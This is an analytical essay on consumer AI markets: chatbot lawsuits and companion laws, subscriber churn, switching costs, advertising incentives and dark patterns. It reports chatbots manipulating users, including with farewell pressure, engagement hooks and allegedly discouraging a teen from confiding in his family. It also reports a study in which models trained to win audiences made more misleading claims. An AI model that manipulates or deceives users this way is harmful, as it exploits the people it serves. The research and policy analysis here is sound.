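In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot and that the company had designed its product to have this effect on children. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle her case and several brought by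 other families. The companies did not disclose the terms, and a settlement does not establish that a product caused a death.

OpenAI faces similar claims about ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company in a California state court. They alleged that their son began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it, and received replies that discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed that November. Most were about adults, whom rules for minors would not protect.

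These cases are allegations, and they can't show how often such harm occurs. Causation is hard to prove because many of the people involved were already unwell. A court has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, and users find it hard to judge a product for themselves because they have to make the same comparison.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. It had then been facing Garcia's lawsuit for a year. Public and legal pressure seem to have mattered more than young users leaving. The ban also took companions away from teenagers who may have benefited from them.

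### What companion laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, and it excludes products such as customer service bots. Companies must make clear that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish its details. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many of these referrals they made.

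The law adds protections for users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

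Of the law's requirements, the crisis procedure best fits the problem of rare harm, because it makes every company have a safeguard that competition might otherwise discourage. Consumer Reports wants a similar legal minimum for financial AI. The reminders look weaker. The law doesn't forbid the manipulative farewells, which worked after five minutes of conversation, long before a three-hour reminder would appear. Most users also already know that a companion is AI, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from AI didn't reduce its influence.

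The extra protections also apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, so a child who gives a false age may get none of them. Stricter age checks would help, but they would require adults to prove their age too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and on the same day vetoed a tougher bill, which would have kept companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He feared that the tougher bill would amount to a ban.

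Laws that focus on harmful messages may miss harm that builds up gradually. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) considers how a relationship with a chatbot develops over time as well as what each reply contains. A child who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends might never receive a prohibited message, but she may get less practice at settling quarrels herself. Children of the Digital Age notes that researchers still need to find out how often this happens and what effects it has.

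Parents can choose for a child only if they know what she is using. She can start confiding in a homework assistant her school recommended, with no new download or payment to alert them. In the Gallup survey, young people with none of the kinds of friendship it covered were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside their family. Safeguards that depend on a watchful adult may therefore do the least for young people who have the fewest people to talk to.

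## How easily users can leave an AI service, and how often they do

About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered a second survey after a year had stopped using it. People who pay for general assistants leave faster, and every major provider loses more than half of its subscribers within a year. Leaving a product therefore seems easier for users than telling which product helps them. But leaving benefits users only if they end up with something better, and it pushes companies to improve only if customers leave because of the companies' faults.

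### What card payments show

The best evidence on how often people leave comes from bank card records. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) searched 114 billion card transactions, made by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026, for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the main analysis kept only months in which a person made at least 20 card payments, so that the researchers were probably seeing the person's main card. Of the 82 million people this left, 2.9 per cent paid at least one of the four companies in April 2026, nearly all for plans that cost $30 a month or less.

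Between 20 and 45 per cent of AI subscribers, depending on the provider, were still paying after a year, a lower share than for many other subscription products. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) gives the study's figures for shorter periods.

| Time since subscribing | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | About 65% |
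| 3 months | 65% | About 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | About 40% |
| 12 months | About 45% | About 30% |

Most people who leave do so early. Of every 100 new OpenAI subscribers, 23 have left after a month. Of the 55 who remain after six months, about ten leave in the next six, or roughly 3 per cent a month. Many people seem to try a subscription and decide against it, as one would expect with a product that people have to use before they can judge it. Those who stay for half a year are much less likely to leave, so a company that let its product get worse slowly might not lose many of them.

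The average AI subscription lasts seven months, according to a finding by the bank PNC reported by CBS News. PNC takes this as a sign that many people find continuing value in these services. The finding is compatible with Kitson's figures, which show that the average new OpenAI subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months, even though more than half have left by the end of that period.

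Some users who stay may not be satisfied. *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), a study of subscriptions in general, estimates that inattention and the trouble of canceling roughly double sellers' revenue from the customers who sign up. A forgotten AI subscription looks the same in card records as one a user relies on every day.

The card records also cover only a small part of the market. OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers (Michigan Public, 2026) and ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), so only about one user in twenty pays. Free users can leave more easily because they have no subscription to cancel, but they may also stop using a service without any company learning why. In the card data, people with higher incomes and people under 55 were more likely to pay.

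The data came from the payments company Fiserv. One of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv and says the company did not direct the study.

### Switching and canceling

A customer who stops paying OpenAI may have moved to a rival, gone back to the free version of ChatGPT, given up on AI or started using a plan that her employer pays for. OpenAI loses her to a rival if she moves to Claude, but keeps her as a user if she goes back to free ChatGPT. A yearly retention rate counts all these customers in the same way, even though their choices affect competition differently.

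Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would downgrade, 14 would switch to a competitor and ten would stop using AI tools. Only about a third of those who would not keep their plan would go to a competitor. The question was hypothetical and the sample small, but the answers suggest that competitors do not gain all the subscribers a company loses.

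### How new models and higher prices move subscribers

People are more likely to switch when a company releases a major new model. Kitson reports that after OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the share of its rival's customers who started paying for it rose by about 25 per cent, and was still 23 per cent above normal the following month. These increases are relative, so if two in every hundred of the rival's customers normally start paying each month, the release raises the number to two and a half. Some of the new subscribers may keep their old subscription.

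A study of app downloads, described by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, gives a different impression. It covered seven major assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that big product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that they took users from rivals. The difference may come from what each study counts. Someone can install a second free app without deleting the first, but is less likely to pay for both. Many new users were also still arriving, so companies could grow without taking each other's customers.

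Egan and colleagues built a model of demand to find out how similar assistants seem to the people who buy them. A person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude might simply like AI a great deal, or might find that each makes the other more useful. The model separates these explanations by including an extra term for having both, here called Γ:

value of both = value of ChatGPT + value of Claude + Γ

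Suppose ChatGPT and Claude each cost $20 a month, and a user values them at $30 and $28. If Γ is zero, she gains $10 from ChatGPT and $8 from Claude, so she buys both. If the two become more alike, so that having both adds little, Γ might fall to −$25. Both together are then worth $33 to her and cost $40, so she buys only ChatGPT. If OpenAI then raises its price by $3, her gain from ChatGPT falls to $7, less than the $8 she would gain from Claude, so she switches. With Γ at zero, she would have kept both after the same price rise.

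Egan and colleagues found that paying for several assistants was common but became less so as the models' abilities grew, and that consumers increasingly treated the services as substitutes. Consumers had much weaker preferences for a particular provider than for AI in general. A fall in the share of people paying for several assistants can therefore be a sign that price competition has become stronger. But people who pay for only one assistant have fewer chances to compare its best version with a rival's.

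Kitson estimates that demand for a model falls by 46 per cent if it becomes 10 per cent more expensive. The subscribers Awan and colleagues surveyed seem less sensitive to price, since 43 per cent said they would have kept their plan after a 25 per cent rise. But demand also depends on new customers, who may choose a cheaper rival from the start. Even if users react strongly to an extra $2 a month, they may not react as strongly to worse advice about a pension, which is much harder to notice.

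### How many assistants people really use

Surveys can include free users, who don't appear in card records. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026, and weighted their answers to match the ages and education of AI users nationally. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-technology company, and recruited the participants through an online panel.

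ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of respondents and Gemini for 25 per cent. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Most people therefore know something about a rival but do not use it regularly. Their knowledge may also be out of date, since an assistant that disappointed someone a year ago has probably changed several times.

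People seem most willing to choose a specialized assistant for tasks where they can see results. Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent of users, but for 33 per cent of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39 per cent. A programmer can quickly test two assistants on the same bug, while someone who wants company has no such test. Claude's share of conversations for company was smaller than its share of coding tasks. Quick feedback may not fully explain this difference, since programmers may also hear more about rival tools from colleagues.

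Awan and colleagues studied more engaged users, recruiting 388 people in late 2025, mainly through online communities interested in technology. About four-fifths of those who gave details used AI every day or almost every day. Among the 170 who gave complete answers, 82 per cent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 53 per cent at least three. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, because a user can simply open another browser tab. That may be true for their participants, but one would expect such engaged users to find switching easiest. Zou's more representative survey shows that having used a second assistant is a poor indication that someone relies on it.

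The first assistant a person uses may have a lasting advantage. People who started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while ChatGPT users who started with another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think this reflects habit, or expectations formed from the first experience. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left before the survey, which would also raise the first group's average.

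Zou found a similar link between use and trust. Of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 per cent ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76 per cent of its users. The gap was 24 points for ChatGPT. Using Claude may have increased people's trust in it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two. If use builds trust, people who never try a less familiar assistant will underrate it, and its maker will find it harder to win them over by improving it.

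### Why market shares disagree

ChatGPT's lead looks very different depending on the measure.

| Measure | ChatGPT's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Americans paying OpenAI, out of those paying any of the four providers | 83% | April 2026 |
| American AI users who name ChatGPT as their main assistant | 58% | June 2026 |
| Share of the chatbot market reported by Hale | Below 50% | June 2026 |

Egan and colleagues found that 2.9 per cent of consumers paid any AI company and 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's customers also paid a rival. According to Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, between 31 and 48 per cent of each AI brand's American card customers are also OpenAI customers. Counting only each person's main assistant removes this overlap but leaves out a second assistant that someone uses once a week.

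Hale reports that ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in June 2026, as more people chose Gemini. The falling share suggests that new users have real alternatives, but it doesn't show that existing users are leaving, because ChatGPT can gain users every month and still lose share if Gemini grows faster.

### The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI made a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users moved to Claude in protest. It is hard to tell from the payment data how large the effect was.

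Claude certainly gained users. Kitson reports that Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports a much smaller increase of about 75 per cent between January and June, based on card payments by a different group of 28 million consumers. The two figures are too far apart to both be good estimates of the same thing, and neither counts free users. The number of free users may also have grown rapidly, since PYMNTS's *AI's Push for Consumer Scale and Enterprise Infrastructure* reports a 60 per cent rise in one month.

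Much of the growth had causes other than the protest. PYMNTS also reports that Claude's paid subscribers had more than doubled since October, and The New Consumer (2026) dates the turning point in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025. Both changes began before the protest. Kitson links the increase between January and April to Claude 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Because the popular new model and the protest came so close together, it's impossible to tell from monthly totals how many people each brought in.

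The possible loss to OpenAI was also limited. In April 2026, 0.5 per cent of the consumers in the card study paid Anthropic. If that was three times the January figure, Anthropic had gained about 0.33 percentage points. Suppose that all of this came from people who had dropped ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI, which still had 2.4 per cent, would then have lost

0.33 / (2.4 + 0.33) ≈ 12 per cent

of its paying customers. The true figure was probably much lower, because some of Claude's new subscribers had never paid for AI before and others kept paying for ChatGPT.

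Counts of people deleting an app can make a protest look larger than it is. For example, if one user in 10,000 normally deletes an app each day and that rate quadruples for a week, the company loses fewer than three in every 1,000 users that week.

The protest does show that some people will leave over something other than price or quality. They objected to what OpenAI might help the military do to others, a kind of harm that users normally ignore when they choose a product. They all learned about the deal from news coverage at the same time. Someone who gets bad advice from an assistant usually has no news report to alert them, and doesn't know whether other users have had the same experience.

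### Whether people leave because a product harms them

Suppose two companies have 100 subscribers each, and 60 of each company's subscribers switch to the other during a year. Each company keeps 40 per cent of its customers, which is within the range Egan and colleagues measured. Yet both end the year with 100 subscribers, and neither has lost money because of its faults. Hirschman described this situation, in which disappointed customers circulate among firms that share the same defect.

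Card records don't include people's reasons for leaving, but the patterns suggest people leave mostly because of new models and prices. Complaints are a further clue. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most about AI, 38 of 170 answers mentioned invented facts, 26 mentioned refusals or blocked content, and only five mentioned sycophancy. People who don't notice or don't mind an assistant's flattery are unlikely to leave because of it.

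Users also can't leave over a practice they don't know about. More than 80 per cent of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 per cent didn't know whether their own assistant's maker used those conversations for training. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves than equally concerned people who didn't. Lack of information seems to be a greater obstacle here than the difficulty of leaving.

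It is also unclear whether people who switch end up better off. Users in the survey by Awan and colleagues rated Claude 3.80 out of 5 on average, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78 each. Some people could still have gained a lot by finding the assistant that suited them best, since averages don't show individual gains. But among 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude, which suggests that some people keep searching without finding what they want.

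A better test would track who leaves after an assistant gets worse in a way that independent testers can measure, such as guessing more often. If people who relied on it for facts then left at a higher rate than people who used it to draft emails, that would show they were leaving because of the harm.

### Memory and import tools

An assistant that remembers its user is harder to replace, because a new one starts without that information. Even so, long-term memory was the second most common request in the survey by Awan and colleagues, after image and video generation.

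A small switching cost can outweigh a real improvement if the improvement won't last. Suppose that a rival's new model is worth $4 a month more to a user, but she expects her own provider to catch up in three months. She would gain $12 by switching. If it would take her an hour and a half to teach the new assistant what the old one knows, and she values that time at $30, she will stay. In general, she switches only if

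monthly gain × months it lasts > switching cost

When companies keep overtaking each other, a better rival stays ahead for only a few months, so even a modest switching cost can keep users from leaving. Users have more to gain by leaving an assistant with a lasting fault. If an assistant's bad advice costs a user $4 a month and will not improve, she would recover the cost of switching in under eight months, but she has to notice the fault first.

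Switching also gets harder over time, because subscribers start with nothing stored in the product and have much more to lose after a year of use. This could be one reason people leave much more slowly after the first few months. Another is that the people who liked the product least will have left by then.

Import tools that AI companies introduced in March 2026 reduce this cost. In the simplest method, the user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers, then gives the text to the new one. If this takes half an hour instead of an hour and a half, the cost in the example falls from $30 to $10, and the user will switch for a gain of $12. The tools could also help people who use two assistants at once, since both could have the same information about them.

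An imported summary may leave out the reasons behind a preference or repeat a mistake the old assistant made about the user. It can't reproduce the files and working arrangements the user built up inside the old product. It also gives the new company a list of private facts about the user, while the old company may keep its own copy.

Users' attachment to a companion is even harder to move to another service. A user can give a new companion a summary saying that she has a sister and dislikes her job, but the character she misses depends on the model that produced it. Some companion apps also press people to stay when they say goodbye. The users who protested against GPT-4o's retirement, by contrast, wanted to stay, but OpenAI removed the model. Being free to leave was of little use to them because the model they preferred was no longer available anywhere.

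### Defaults and bundles

Many people come across an assistant because it is already on their phone or in their office software. Google puts Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office, and Meta AI appears inside WhatsApp and Instagram. Comparing the share of people in Zou's figures who had used each assistant in the previous month with the share who used it as their main one gives a rough test of how much this placement helps an assistant become people's main one.

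| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant | Share of its users for whom it is the main one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Copilot and Meta AI reach many people, but few of them make either one their main assistant. ChatGPT is by far the most successful at becoming people's main assistant, even though most people have to seek it out. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) likewise finds that Gemini has broad reach but that most consumers who have a choice still pick ChatGPT. So far, being built into other products has done more to get people to try Copilot, Meta AI and Gemini than to make them loyal users.

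Gemini shows that the advantage can still be large. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes how Google began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search in early 2026. A user has to explain less to an assistant that can already see her emails and bookings. Importing a list of remembered facts into a rival wouldn't give it the same access, because her emails stay with Google and new ones arrive every day.

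Bundling also changes the price comparison. If a user's office software includes an assistant at no extra charge and a rival costs $20 a month, the rival has to be worth at least $20 a month more to her to justify switching. If it is worth only $15 more, she may stay with the bundled assistant, even if she knows it is worse and could leave in a minute.

Defaults may keep people using a service even when they could easily leave. In Zou's survey, people whose main assistant was Gemini were the least likely to divide their tasks among several assistants (38 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of Claude's users). Yet they gave the difficulty of switching the lowest rating as a reason for their choice. They may be content, or they may never have had a reason to look elsewhere. Users could also change the default search engine on their phones and browsers, yet a US federal court ruled in 2024 that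 Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be that default.

### When an employer or school chooses

Some people don't choose their assistant. In Zou's survey, only 28 per cent of paid Copilot plans were personal, compared with 79 per cent of paid ChatGPT plans. An employer or school provided the rest of the Copilot plans. Nordqvist points out that an organization buying AI for its staff also has to think about security, administrative controls and training costs. These can matter more to it than whether the assistant gives the best answers.

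An employee who dislikes the AI product her employer provides can complain, but she can't cancel the contract. She may be able to use another assistant on her own account, unless her employer forbids it. Copilot's share of work tasks was roughly double its share of personal ones, such as seeking advice or companionship. People seem to use Copilot where their employer provides it and choose something else at home, though the gap may also reflect Copilot's design for office work.

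Employers can put more pressure on a provider than individuals can if they test its product and threaten to take thousands of subscriptions elsewhere. But they will test for what they care about, so an assistant that makes staff faster this month but less skilled next year might pass, particularly if the employer expects them to have left by then.

Students can at least ignore a tool their school provides, and most students with access to the University of Maryland's AI tutor did.

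### Whether there will be good rivals to move to

Easy switching helps users little if all the alternatives disappear. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Water supply is an example, because a second company would have to duplicate the first one's pipes. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly. Others warn that the leading companies could still become entrenched.

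The cost of training is the main reason to suspect a natural monopoly. A company has to pay it before serving anyone, and it doesn't rise with the number of users. Suppose training costs $10 billion a year and serving each of 500 million customers costs $50 a year. A single company would spend $70 per customer, while four companies of equal size would spend $130, because each has to pay for its own training. If serving a customer costs $200 a year instead, the figures are $220 and $280. The single company is still cheaper, but its advantage falls from almost half to about a fifth.

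The case for a natural monopoly weakens as AI companies spend more on running their models. Lisa quotes an investor who says usage per customer is "surging", which would raise these costs. Differences between products can also weaken it. If programmers prefer one assistant and writers another, a single company would save on training but might serve one group worse.

Egan and colleagues provide evidence that the leading companies' models have converged in ability and that customers have only weak preferences among providers, so none can charge much more than the others. Awan and colleagues cite earlier work by Bommasani and others, who expected competition to last because switching is easy and network effects are small. A network effect makes a product, such as a messaging app, more useful as more people join. An AI assistant can draft a letter equally well whether or not the user's friends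 use it too.

Strong price competition could, however, reduce the number of competitors. Suppose that each of the 500 million customers leaves a provider with $80 a year after the cost of serving her. The number of providers that can cover $10 billion of training costs is then

500 million × $80 / $10 billion = 4

If competition cuts the $80 to $40, only two companies can survive. Companies could respond by training cheaper models or by earning more from businesses and advertisers, and investors can cover losses for years. But a market with four well-funded rivals in 2026 may have fewer by 2036. Lisa reports doubts about whether AI companies can build lasting subscription businesses when so many customers leave.

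The warnings of entrenchment are mostly about what keeps customers in place, rather than about costs. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) recall in *Contested Ground* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Many of those early users have built up a history with it since. Zou notes that this stored context makes switching harder, so early concentration could last. Both sides could be right, because a market may have room for several companies and still have one that keeps its customers through memory, habit and defaults, even after a rival has made something better.

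The low retention rates are evidence that users have not been strongly locked in so far. But much of that evidence is about paying customers in years when assistants stored little user history and changed fast. If models improve more slowly, fewer new releases will draw users away, and users will have longer histories to leave behind.

### What portability rules would add

A portability rule gives users a right to take their data to another provider, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already includes one. Under Article 20, people can obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a common machine-readable format, and can have it sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. European regulators say this right does not cover what a company has inferred about a person. A user's own messages to an assistant would normally qualify,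 but the profile the assistant built from them might not, and without that profile she would have to explain everything again to a new assistant.

The voluntary import tools partly fill this gap, but they rely on the company that is about to lose a customer. That company can train its assistant to give a short or incomplete answer when a user asks it to write out what it remembers. A rule could require a complete export that includes the stored profile. It could also set a common format, which would help small companies most because they could then accept users from any rival without building a separate tool for each.

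Continuous access would go further than a single export. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the very large platforms it designates as gatekeepers to provide it. If a similar rule applied to assistants, a user could keep two of them up to date with the same information and move a task from one to the other at any time. But very private conversations would be copied to more places, and a criminal who tricked the user into approving a transfer could obtain them all at once. The conversations may also contain other people's secrets, and those people would have no say in the transfer.

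Data portability would do little for people who stay with an assistant because it is the default, because it comes bundled with other products, or because they are attached to it. It doesn't show which assistant is better, but it could make comparing them easier. If a user had her past conversations in a standard format, she could put fifty questions from last month to a rival assistant and compare its answers with the ones she acted on, including those she now knows were wrong.

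## Whether AI companies earn more by helping users or by exploiting them

Users who leave a company's bad AI product put pressure on the company only if it earns less without them. That depends on who pays the company and for what. OpenAI sells subscriptions, charges developers by usage, and has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026.

### What each source of revenue rewards

A company that charges a flat subscription makes money when users renew, but heavy use raises its costs. Suppose a user pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 5 cents to run. The company keeps $15 if she has 100 conversations, keeps nothing if she has 400, and loses $10 if she has 600. It therefore has little reason to waste her time, but it has a reason to limit her use or answer her with a cheaper model.

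Usage fees make heavy users profitable, but they also reward inefficient work. If a company charges for every page of text its agent processes, it earns five times as much when the agent needs five attempts at a task as when it succeeds on the first. Like a driver at a repair shop, the user may not be able to tell how much of the work was necessary.

With advertising, the company earns money from the user's attention and from its influence over what she buys. A sales commission depends more directly on the purchase. Suppose the company earns 10 per cent if she buys a $200 suitcase through its assistant and 3 per cent if she buys a better one for $180. It makes $20 on the first and $5.40 on the second.

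| Source of revenue | How it rewards helping the user | How it can reward harming her |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | She renews if the product is useful | Limits on use, cheaper answers, difficult cancellation |
| Usage fees | She brings more work if the results are good | Long answers and repeated attempts |
| Advertising | She comes back, and some ads help her | Longer chats and influence over purchases |
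| Sales commission | She buys again if the advice was good | Recommending whatever pays the company most |

### Advertising in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions. The ads carry a "sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer. Advertisers see totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the conversations. During the test, OpenAI said it would not show ads near topics such as health and politics.

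*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads are selected by a language model that works out from several messages what the user may want, followed by an auction among advertisers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this selection is separate from the system that writes the answers. The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to change a particular answer, but it doesn't determine what OpenAI rewards when it trains the model that writes the answers.

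ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By late August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by October. The yearly rate of ad revenue reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). That rate may not last, because it projects revenue from a shopping peak over a whole year.

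Even at the December rate, ads would bring in only about $3 a year per weekly user. Revenue per person who sees ads would be higher, since some users are on plans without them. An $8 monthly subscription brings in $96 a year, as much as ads would from 32 average users.

Google may follow. It has tested ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, and is hiring an engineering director to develop them for the Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that the listing describes using several messages from a chat to choose relevant ads. Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work.

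### Whether ads reward time or influence

OpenAI says in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company had already said it wanted people to use ChatGPT only when it was helpful, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*.

OpenAI's costs give it some reason to keep this promise. A user who sends 50 messages and brings in 6 cents from ads each week earns the company about a tenth of a cent per message. If a reply costs more than that to produce, a longer chat loses money unless it makes her more likely to subscribe. This incentive will weaken if replies become cheaper or ads bring in more money.

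AI companies may be more tempted to influence what users buy than to keep them chatting longer. A hotel chain would probably pay more to reach someone who is choosing a hotel than someone who has spent the evening discussing novels. OpenAI promises that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers, but users can't easily check this. They can see whether an ad is labeled, but not why ChatGPT recommended one mattress over another.

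In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few users dismissed them. The low dismissal rate could mean that people liked the ads, ignored them or didn't recognize them as ads. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding a labeled sponsored product to the answers of randomly chosen users, recording what everyone bought, and then asking which parts of the answer an advertiser had paid for. If the ad increased sales even among people who hadn't noticed the sponsorship, the label would not be protecting them.

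### Manipulative design without ads

Companies can also manipulate users when they have no ads to sell. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 design patterns that could deceive or manipulate chatbot users. They took the patterns from research on websites, games and other technology, choosing those that could apply to chatbots, so the count doesn't measure how often chatbots manipulate users.

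Joshi and colleagues found examples of some of the patterns. ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with another question or suggestion, and ChatGPT sometimes hints at information it will reveal if the user continues. One ChatGPT pop-up made the button to keep chatting more prominent than the option to stop, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statements about time. ChatGPT has also shown users how many messages they have left with a better model, counting down as it urged them to upgrade.

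Some of this may be harmless or unintentional. A follow-up question, for example, can help someone who doesn't know what to ask next. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies show ads to people when they are emotionally vulnerable. They also had not seen a chatbot threaten to delete a user's memories unless she paid, but they warn that a company could do this to users who are attached to an AI companion.

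A company that sells subscriptions still has a motive to exploit its users. Even if it loses money on long conversations, it may want users to form a habit so that they renew. It may also make the free version frustrating enough that users pay for a better one.

### When rivals compete to exploit users

Competition can make products worse if companies earn more by exploiting users than by serving them. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* calls this "toxic competition". Its main example is behavioral advertising, which uses personal data to target each person. The essay cites a UK competition authority estimate that companies make around 70 per cent less revenue without this targeting. When companies earn money this way, more competitors means more companies that profit from collecting data and influencing people.

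Suppose two companies each offer a free assistant that costs $4 per user to run. One builds detailed profiles of its users and earns $10 from each, while the other refuses to and earns $3. The first can spend up to $6 per user on a better model, but the second loses $1 on every user. People can see that the first company's assistant is better, but not what the company does with their data. Revenue from profiling pays for the improvement, much as a hidden fee pays for a credit card's low advertised price. The companies also share a bias toward whatever advertisers pay for, and under the market alignment theorems, adding companies with the same bias doesn't cancel it.

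The 70 per cent figure may be too high for chatbots. A website often has to use a visitor's past behavior to guess what she wants, whereas someone who asks an assistant to compare tents has just said what she wants. An ad based on that question could be valuable without a profile. OpenAI lets users turn off personalized ads, so it could measure how much revenue it loses when they do.

The essay also reports that Meta's AI tools increased time spent on Facebook by 8 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent, and raised advertisers' success in turning viewers into customers by 7 per cent. This shows that a company can use AI both to hold users' attention for longer and to influence what they buy. But those users may not have been worse off, and the results may not apply to assistants, which people use differently from social networks.

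The essay calls for laws that ban manipulative design and make privacy the default, after which companies could compete to protect users. It cites Apple's rule that apps must clearly ask people for permission to track them. Most people chose privacy, so many users will protect themselves if the choice is simple. But the rule came from the company that controls the phone, not from a rival app trying to win customers.

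### Training AI to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou, tested whether AI becomes less honest when researchers train it to win over an audience. They used two small models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them, and the researchers trained the first model on the winning message. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

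The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and stories. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for models that also learned from the comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
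| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty usually rose along with success, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The main exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. On average, the campaign messages also used more populist language, and the social media posts encouraged more harmful behavior.

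The paper's headline percentages make some of these changes look larger and more certain than they are. It reports a 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales messages, or about three more misleading messages in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and the rate rose in only one of those checks. In the other two, it was 2.54 per cent both before and after training. The evidence from Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, because disinformation nearly tripled and all three checks gave similar results.

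The results also depended on the simulated audience. When the researchers described its members with facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaigns still rose. But disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

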